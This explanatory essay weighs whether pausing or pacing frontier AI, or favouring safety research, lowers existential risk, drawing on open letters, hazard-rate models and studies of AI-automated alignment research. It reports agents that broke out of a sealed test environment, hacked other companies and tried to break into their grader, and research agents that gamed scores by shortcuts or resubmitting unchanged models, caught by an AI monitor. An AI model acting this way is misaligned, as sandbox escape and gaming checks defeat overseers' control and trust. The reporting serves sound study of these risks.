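# Would slowing AI progress, or putting understanding ahead of capabilities, reduce existential risk?

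## What slowing AI and favouring understanding would mean

Some people propose slowing AI progress to lower existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. They argue that making AI safe takes time, and that companies are improving their systems faster than anyone is learning to control them. A related proposal would leave the overall pace alone but have people gain a good understanding of AI systems before building much stronger ones. For years, both ideas circulated mainly among researchers and campaigners outside the leading AI companies, but in 2026 the heads of some of those companies began to argue for slowing down.

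### The systems and the danger

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build these systems by running enormous calculations on specialised chips, which is called training. They use the same kind of chips to run the finished systems for customers (called inference) and to run experiments that teach researchers how to build the next ones. Computing power, or "compute", is therefore the main input at every stage. It is also the easiest input for a government to control, because the chips come from a very specific supply chain, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, are much harder to monitor or prevent.

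Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it) and testing. Understanding work is the part of safety research that studies how AI systems work, what they can do and how they fail. In practice, these categories overlap. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities.

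Minds changed in 2026 because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so each generation brings the next one sooner. In June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That figure overstates how much of the research AI had taken over, because writing code is only part of it and someone still has to choose the experiments and judge the results. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors.

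The danger here is loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them in ways those people can no longer stop or undo. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed a small case in which some of its agents broke out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. Amodei adds that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. The economic damage was minimal. Writing in September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

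Even that would fall well short of extinction. The incident is decent evidence that today's agents will sometimes break through limits people set, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do. Some computer scientists, including Yann LeCun, doubt that superintelligent machines would have any built-in desire to preserve themselves.

### Proposals that are easy to confuse

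One way to tell the proposals apart is to ask what the chips would be doing under each.

A ban would prohibit anyone from building a certain class of AI system, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A ban can be permanent, but the best-known version has conditions for lifting it.

A pause is a temporary stop to improving frontier capabilities. The AI Futures Project describes a simple version in which the government requires companies to use all of their compute to serve outside customers. Companies can keep selling existing products but have no chips left for training. The group sees this as a stopgap until rules for resuming are ready.

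Pacing, in the narrower sense, means deliberately keeping capability progress below full speed without stopping it. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, whereas the AI Futures Project counts a temporary pause as one option for pacing. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about risk, because a company that stops and later restarts may behave quite differently from one that has been moving slowly throughout.

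Any of these could apply worldwide or in one country alone. A slowdown that binds only American companies would let foreign rivals catch up, though the AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would also slow somewhat because they would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

Differential development means speeding up protective technology and knowledge relative to the dangerous kind, whatever the overall pace. It does not require a slowdown if new money and people go into safety while capability research carries on as before. But when the budget is fixed, chips moved to safety experiments are no longer available to capability researchers, so in practice favouring understanding usually means at least a mild slowdown.

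Writers often treat slowing AI and favouring understanding as one idea, sometimes on purpose. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) uses "slowing down dangerous AI" to cover three things: slower progress overall, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Two people who favour "slowing AI" in her sense could still disagree about nearly every practical measure.

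### From Bostrom to the open letters

The oldest of these ideas is differential technological development, a principle the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in the early 2000s. It calls for holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. The principle suits people who doubt that anyone can stop technology as a whole, because it only requires that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Grace cites it for moving investment from projects that produce large but poorly understood capabilities to projects that help people understand them ("theory before scaling"), which is very close to what supporters of understanding work want today.

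By 2022, Grace wrote, people worried about extinction from AI seriously considered differential progress and not speeding AI up, but mostly dismissed actively slowing it down without much examination. The reasons she collected for dismissing it have hardly changed since. People thought campaigners would mostly slow the careful companies and the United States, leaving AI development to reckless companies and other countries. Coordinating the whole world looked extremely difficult. Safety researchers would be turning against friends in the AI companies, whose goodwill they needed. Some people also thought fast progress was safer, for instance because safety work goes best just before the dangerous system arrives.

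Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI research, though she thought the first-pass answer should be "probably". She criticised people who met the enormous difficulty of designing a safe superintelligence with enthusiasm but treated the difficulty of coordination as a reason to give up. She also argued that restraint is ordinary, and listed technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics, from nuclear energy to human cloning. US regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that a society can give up large benefits out of caution, but it is weaker evidence against the arms-race objection, since no country stood to gain power over the others by developing a strep vaccine first.

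Three months later slowing down was front-page news. More than 30,000 people eventually signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, but the companies did not pause. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the time writing shared safety protocols. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the proposal was not a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The signatories also called for differential development, with research turning towards making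 existing systems safer, more interpretable and more reliable.

The next large appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025, set no fixed period. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000 and reported that the early ones included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters later showed 134,015. This is a much stronger demand than the six-month pause requested in 2023, because a condition such as scientific consensus might take decades to meet, or might never be met.

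In 2026 people inside the AI companies took up the argument. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, Axios reported. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier together. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses, they did not call for a stop or a pause.

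The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures on the letter by 2 August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Andrew Trask, whom Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed by the first evening. The letter is therefore good evidence of concern near the top of the companies, but little evidence of what the typical employee thinks, since those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy or preferred not to sign letters.

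In September, Amodei went further than the July signatories, who wanted the option of slowing down, and argued that companies should slow down now. His plan begins by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. The next steps are common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when, in his view, the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

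Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was less impressed, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company's interest in slowing the race does not make the argument for slowing it wrong, but it is a good reason to want somebody else to set the pace and check that it is kept.

Governments have so far focused on oversight. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders and ministers called for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards a possible international institution. They did not ask for a slower pace, and nobody from the United States or China had joined them at publication. Mark Brakel (2026), responding for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*,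 argued that countries should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), issued in November by six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, named loss of control as a risk and promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. By early December Amodei had written a second essay proposing, among other measures, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

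### Where people stand

Supporters of a general slowdown believe that safety work is falling behind and that more time before the most dangerous systems arrive would let it catch up. They include the Future of Life Institute, the AI Futures Project and now Amodei and Altman, and their aims range from a prohibition to somewhat slower progress.

Others want faster progress in the United States. They expect powerful AI to arrive whatever Americans do, and would rather it arrived first in a democracy. Many add that delay would mean more deaths and less prosperity. The Trump administration gave its AI Action Plan of 2025 the title *Winning the Race*, and the investor Marc Andreessen has long argued that slowing AI down will lead to deaths. Cheng (2026) observes in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that the agreement between the two companies did not end the pressure for faster progress.

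The third position, which derives from Bostrom, is that the balance between understanding and capabilities matters more than the speed of either. Delaying AI by a year does little good if nobody learns anything in that time, and a year of fast progress may be tolerable if knowledge of how the systems fail grows even faster. People who hold the other two positions can accept much of this, and many do, which makes it the least controversial of the three and the hardest to define.

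### Carlsmith's three factors

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sets out the camps' disagreement more clearly by distinguishing three "security factors" in developing advanced AI. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

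Understanding work contributes to the first two factors, while pauses and pacing belong to the third. The factors also depend on one another. Without good risk evaluation, scientists would have no sound basis for the consensus that is supposed to end the prohibition in the 2025 statement. Good risk evaluation is not enough without restraint, because a company could learn that its next system is too dangerous and have no means of keeping itself, or its rivals, from building it.

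Carlsmith's basic case for restraint is that developers need time to make sure that each new generation of AI will not destroy humanity, and if at some stage they don't have enough, they will fail. He thinks AI systems that do safety research would help a lot, but they need time too. He therefore strongly favours "building the brakes", so that restraint is possible if the evidence shows it is needed, and he thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably already be using them quite a lot.

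He doubts that existing governments can do this well. Simply halting progress, which he calls "red-lighting", is the easier part. An international body that also had to keep safety research going and approve each further step would probably need access to algorithms that countries and companies want to keep secret. Restraint could also concentrate power in whoever runs the system or let authoritarian states gain ground, and a badly run attempt might cause a political backlash without improving safety.

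## How delay adds and removes risk

Delay gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, but it also gives the systems already in use more time to go wrong. Whether slowing down lowers existential risk depends on which effect is larger. A little mathematics makes the two easier to compare, and advocates of faster and slower progress use much the same mathematics.

### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened already. Hazards from successive months add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

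P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can only happen once, so the later months only matter if the world gets that far. The gap widens as the danger grows. An H of 1 means a probability of 63 percent, and an H of 1.386 means 75 percent.

H is convenient because the danger of waiting and the danger of going ahead add up to the total. But the same cut in H removes less risk when H is higher. Lowering H from 0.1 to zero removes 9.5 percentage points of risk, whereas lowering it from 1.386 to 1.286 removes only 2.6.

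### State hazard and step hazard

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, the danger of being in a certain state, from step risk, the danger of moving to a new one. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with asteroids. An asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year in which it could happen. Step risk depends on which steps people take, not on how long they wait between them.

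The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares AI development to climbing a mountain, where each day at high altitude and each stretch climbed is dangerous. For AI, state hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world. The longer people use it, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet.

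Real incidents can be hard to classify as step or state hazard. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, the danger may have come from trying something new, which would make it step hazard. If running the same agents for another month carried the same chance of another escape, it was state hazard. One incident isn't enough to tell which it was, but the distinction matters because delay affects the two differently.

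Gan puts both effects of delay into one equation. It covers the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control.

Hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) · speed] · e^(−S)

F is the capability of the most advanced system, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. State hazard, h(F), is the danger per month of having a system of that capability in use. Step hazard per month is k(F), the danger of each unit of capability gained, multiplied by speed, the number of units gained per month. During a pause, speed is zero, so step hazard disappears, but state hazard continues.

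S is safety knowledge, the accumulated results of safety research. When S is 0, e^(−S) equals 1 and the hazard is not reduced. Each additional 0.69 of S halves the hazard. This definition keeps the algebra simple but hides the hardest practical problem, which is that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

In the equation, safety knowledge also reduces both hazards by the same proportion, which is a strong assumption. A tool that catches misbehaviour in systems already in use might do little to reduce the danger of training a new one. In Gan's main scenario, lessons from today's systems also remain fully useful for much stronger ones, but in reality they might not.

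### Slowing down without learning anything

Suppose safety research achieves nothing, so S stays at zero. A company that covers the same ground more slowly then makes catastrophe more likely. To see why, add up the hazard over capability levels instead of months. The time spent at each level is 1/speed, so

H = ∫ h(F)/speed dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where the integral signs mean adding up over every level from 0 to 1. The state part multiplies the monthly danger at each level by the months spent there, so halving the speed doubles it. In the step part, speed has cancelled out. Going half as fast halves the step hazard per month, but it also doubles the number of months.

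For example, suppose that at full speed state hazard and step hazard each add up to 0.3. H is then 0.6, and the probability of catastrophe is 45 percent. At half speed, state hazard rises to 0.6 and step hazard stays at 0.3, so H is 0.9 and the probability is 59 percent.

Gan proves that if safety research does nothing, a company raises the probability of catastrophe by limiting capability research to a smaller, constant share of its compute. The same is true if safety research works but achieves very little. In Gan's numerical scenario, cutting capability research's share from 50 to 7.7 percent stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. If safety research does nothing, the cut raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent.

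Five points is a small increase for a year of extra exposure because, in Gan's formulas, about 11 of the 12 extra months fall in the first half of the capability range, when the systems are still fairly safe. A year of delay near the end of the range would add far more risk.

This argument assumes that the slow company and the fast one eventually reach the same capabilities. Stopping for good avoids the step hazard of all the remaining steps. A lasting prohibition on superintelligence would do this, but the state hazard of existing systems would continue for as long as the prohibition lasted. People could also lower state hazard by taking a dangerous system out of use. Gan's equation omits this option because it makes state hazard depend only on the capability of the best system and on safety knowledge. Withdrawal would be feasible for a system on one company's servers, but much less so for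 one that thieves or the company had already spread around the world.

### When learning makes delay worthwhile

If safety research works, a slower company reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), describes this as the benefit of slowing down, and the extra months at each level as the drawback.

The comparison is simplest for a pause after which the company continues as it would have done, only later. Let m be the safety knowledge gained in a month of pause, which, when small, is roughly the fraction of all later hazard that the month removes. Let A be the hazard still ahead if there is no pause. Let w be the monthly hazard during the pause, which is the current system's state hazard after allowing for existing safety knowledge.

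A month's pause removes about m × A of future hazard and adds about w while people wait. It therefore lowers the risk when

m · A > w

and breaks even when the two sides are equal. In words, delay is worthwhile if the future danger it removes exceeds the present danger it prolongs. Gan traces this condition partly to an earlier model by the writer Damon Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which asks when to deploy a superintelligent system if waiting is dangerous too.

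Dividing both sides by A gives m > w/A, so a pause is justified if safety research removes more than a fraction w/A of later hazard each month. At the start of Gan's scenario, w is 0.00235 a month and A is 1.386, so the threshold is about 0.17 percent a month. Safety research in the scenario removes 8.3 percent a month, about fifty times as much.

The case for an early pause could therefore hold even if safety research is far less productive than Gan supposes. It depends much more on the first system of the takeoff period being fairly safe to live with and the later ones being extremely dangerous. Someone who thinks the early systems are already very dangerous, or that the later ones won't be, would reach a quite different conclusion.

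The condition becomes harder to meet as capability rises, because the current system is more dangerous (w is larger) and less danger remains ahead (A is smaller). In Gan's scenario, the monthly hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 by the end of the takeoff period, with three quarters of the total hazard falling in the last 3 months. A pause with the usual amount of safety research stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. If the company moves its capability researchers' chips to safety during the pause, m is higher and the cut-off is month 16.7. If it gives all its chips to customers instead, the cut-off is month 14.8.

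There are reasons to expect later pauses to do better than this. Stronger AI might make safety research more productive, which would raise m. Gan's main scenario also includes no danger after the takeoff period, on the assumption that expert-level AI under human control could help align its successors. If danger continues after that, A is larger, and so is the value of learning something before the end.

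For a pause of δ months, the exact change in cumulative hazard is

ΔH = −(mA − w) · (1 − e^(−mδ))/m

The fraction at the end is always positive, so whether a pause helps or hurts depends only on how mA compares with w. The length of the pause affects only how much it helps or hurts. If the first month helps, later months also help, but by less and less, because the earlier ones have already removed some of the danger. Reasons to end a helpful pause, such as rivals catching up or people going without the benefits of better AI, have to come from outside the formula.

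### From 75 to 40 percent

The AI Futures Project judges the probability of catastrophe to be 75 percent if companies go at full speed, and about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan's main worked example starts from these judgments and represents the safer option as a 12-month pause at the very start of the takeoff period. During the pause, the company's computing power stays fixed and its safety research continues at the usual rate.

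At full speed, a 75 percent probability means H = 1.386.

During the pause there is no step hazard. State hazard begins at 0.00235 a month, falls as safety knowledge accumulates, and adds up to 0.018 over the year.

Each month of the pause adds 0.0861 to S, so the year adds 1.03. This multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. Adding the 0.018 of hazard from the pause itself gives H = 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent.

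The calculation shows how productive safety research would have to be if both of the AI Futures Project's judgments were right and a pause were a fair stand-in for the group's proposal. Gan chose 0.0861 so that the answer would be 40 percent, so the result is not evidence that a year's pause would have this effect. Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates", and the companion paper treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range.

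The same formula also covers pauses that go badly. The first two rows of the table are Gan's example, and each of the other two changes one thing. In the third row, nobody learns anything during the year, and in the fourth, the pause begins at month 17 of the 18-month takeoff period.

| | Hazard during the pause | Hazard before and after | Total H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
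| Full speed | none | 1.386 | 1.386 | 75% |
| Pause at the start | 0.018 | 0.493 | 0.511 | 40% |
| Pause at the start, nothing learned | 0.028 | 1.386 | 1.414 | 76% |
| Pause at month 17 | 1.37 | 0.96 | 2.33 | 90% |

A wasted year at the start adds less than one percentage point of risk, while a useful one removes 35 points, so pausing then is an excellent bet even for someone who doubts that the time would be well spent. The pause at month 17 is a very bad bet, although researchers learn at the same rate. The world spends that year with a system that, by Gan's formulas, is nearly 80 times as dangerous per month as the one at the start.

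The 90 percent figure isn't a literal forecast, since people who noticed the danger would presumably try to switch the system off. Still, if a government waits for unmistakable signs of danger before pausing, a pause alone may no longer help. The table also leaves out the growth of computing power during a pause, which changes how quickly a company progresses once it resumes development.

### Why faster progress could still lower risk

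In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use similar accounting to argue for faster technological progress. They consider technology as a whole and every existential risk that humans create, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They ask whether a catastrophe ever happens, however far in the future.

They begin with state hazard alone. Each level of technology has its own hazard rate, and a growing society passes through each level once, spending less time there if progress is faster. If technology never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, but if it does, faster progress lowers the total risk.

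Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this setting, because any fixed hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe certain if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to the technology of 1924, when the hazard rate may have been much lower than it is now. Humanity would then face the nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

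They also argue that people will give up more for safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In the paper's equations, a planner chooses x, the fraction of possible consumption to allow, and the hazard rate is proportional to A^α · x^β. Here A is the level of technology, not the hazard ahead as in Gan's condition, and α and β set how strongly A and x affect the hazard rate.

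A poor society sets x to 1 and accepts growing danger. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner begins to cut x, and the hazard rate can fall even though technology keeps getting more dangerous. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some describe pollution the same way. The hazard rate falls fast enough to make long-term survival possible only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly as people get richer. Many economists think it does, but this is an assumption about human preferences and doesn't follow from anything about technology.

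In their numerical illustration, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall roughly 25 years from now. Jumping ten years ahead raises humanity's chance of long-term survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, from 65 percent.

At that rate, a one-year delay exposes the world to about a tenth of a percentage point of risk. Removing even one percentage point of AI risk would therefore justify a delay of several years. The wealth effect takes decades in their illustration, so it would do little during an 18-month takeoff unless AI made people rich extraordinarily quickly.

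More importantly, the result assumes that growth speeds up every relevant technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed timetable, however fast other technology grows. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.9, the hazard summed over all time is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.1, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain. In this example, a small acceleration removes any chance of survival because safety no longer improves fast enough to offset the growth in technology.

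Gan's equation is much closer to this counterexample than to the main result. In it, safety knowledge accumulates with months of research, so a company that develops a capability sooner has less protection when it arrives. In most of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, by contrast, safety comes from technology and wealth, and faster growth brings both sooner. Gan's equation seems the better guide for frontier AI over a year or two, though less so if the most capable systems did most of the safety research.

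### If danger rises faster than speed

So far, step hazard per month has been proportional to speed, so slowing down leaves its total unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider cases where the monthly hazard is proportional to speed raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the monthly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the number of months, so the total changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

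If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total. The economist Charles Jones assumes this in a model that treats each new technology as a round of Russian roulette, so stopping lowers the total but slowing down does not. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, and halving the speed halves it even if nobody learns anything along the way.

Developing new technologies at the same time, rather than one after another, could plausibly raise or lower risk. Two that arrive together might interact badly, or people might be too busy with one to notice a problem with the other. But a single safety measure can sometimes cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many biology laboratories are running. Protective equipment is different, because each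 laboratory needs its own.

Engineers who move quickly have less time to learn from each AI system before training the next. That is an obvious reason to expect a ζ above 1, but Gan's equation already includes the benefit of this learning as safety knowledge, so using it again to justify a higher ζ would double-count it in the argument for slowing down.

When both hazards are present and ζ is above 1, there can be a safest speed. Suppose ζ is 2 and the total hazard at full speed is 1.386, of which a quarter is state hazard and three quarters is step hazard. The safest speed is then about 58 percent of full speed, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 70 percent without any help from safety research. Below a third of full speed, the added state hazard outweighs the reduction in step hazard, and the risk is higher than at full speed. If the two hazards are equal at full speed,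 as Gan assumes, full speed is the safest, and slowing down helps only if people learn something in the extra time.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the newer version of the paper, concludes that the growth rate which minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage on the case where hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. In that case, faster growth increases transition risk, so the safest growth rate may have a limit, but it stays above zero whenever some state risk exists.

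A world that cut the pace of frontier AI progress by nine tenths would still have a positive growth rate, so the result is a much better argument against stopping forever than against slowing down. It isn't decisive even against stopping forever because, according to the same passage, permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding the most advanced experiments altogether.

In these models, a planner who sees danger rising with speed adopts more cautious policy, so faster progress can lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equations exaggerate this effect by treating every safety measure as if it worked like wastewater monitoring. They also assume that the planner balances safety and consumption optimally, and they acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse the result.

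They also don't oppose regulating dangerous technology. In their account, much of the benefit of growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner. They favour well-targeted safety measures that slow general progress only slightly. Slowing the development of only the most capable AI systems might qualify, but less so if the rest of science and the economy comes to depend on those systems.

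## How much safety extra time buys

Whether delay lowers risk depends above all on how much a month of safety research reduces later danger. Gan's figure of 8.3 percent is an assumption, and advocates of slowing AI disagree widely about how productive the research is.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei believes extra time would have done little for safety in 2023 but would do a great deal now. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Slowing down to study those problems then would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in these ways, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that if companies had another year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of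 something going seriously wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from that year's models. He would have had the whole world pause if it had been up to him. He expected a long wait because alignment needed breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict, and he thought even decades might not be enough. He was much less sure about a partial pause, which he thought could lead to a faster and more intense race.

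Nobody paused, so it is hard to say who was right about 2023. But Amodei's comparison with bacteria applies only to research that requires a sophisticated model. Karnofsky also wanted time for information security, which he thought could take years to build up, and companies could have worked on that however sophisticated their models were.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, though he still rejected a pause. The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think anyone is a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research.

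Some of this disagreement may be about how much risk is acceptable. If Gan's figures are right, a company that pauses for one year at the start of the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. A two-year pause lowers it to 18 percent, and getting below 5 percent takes about four years. Even an endless pause would leave nearly 3 percent, because the existing system is somewhat dangerous until researchers have learned how to make it safer. Two people could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether two years is enough. Lifland also expects the research itself to be slow, so his doubts are not only about how much risk is acceptable.

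### AI systems as safety researchers

Amodei's argument implies that safety research gets more productive as AI gets more capable, because researchers have better systems to study. AI systems can also do some of the research themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is vital because human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow. In 2026 there was finally some evidence on how well AI systems do this work.

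In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues give AI agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small "teacher" model labels some data, often wrongly. The agents have to train a larger model on those labels so that it performs as well as if the labels had all been correct. A score of 1 means the larger model reaches that level, and 0 means it does no better than its teacher.

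Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents' methods did less well elsewhere. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), a plainer account of the same study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been noise. This trial shows that a very strong result on small models may bring little improvement on the larger models that matter. It doesn't show that the approach fails on large models, because they tried only one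 idea there, with a simple way of scoring.

Results from later work transferred better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model to fix it. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

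The top method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a test that the agents hadn't been optimizing for. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

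Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of its behaviour in simulated situations, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. This is the best evidence so far that each generation of AI could help align the next, but it covers only ten problems that people already knew how to test for.

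These studies make it quite likely that AI is speeding up the parts of safety research whose results can be scored. The other parts could still limit the overall pace. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, the research would only go twice as fast.

People still seem important for deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents creating new benchmarks and found that humans played a pivotal role in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents from a human idea made no difference, but their agents already had benchmarks to work towards. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing good tests.

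Chen and colleagues also give a reason why safety might fall behind. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each experiment took half an hour. More serious failures may only appear when an AI system works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Capability researchers usually get feedback sooner. AI could then speed up safety research but speed up capability research more.

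### Research that nobody can check

Agents cheated in both studies. On the mathematics task, one of Wen and colleagues' agents noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the larger model to choose that answer. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. They caught this by having an AI monitor review everything the agents did, including their written reasoning, after each run. A monitor can spot an agent that breaks the rules, but much of alignment research has no clear standard for telling whether an honest result is right.

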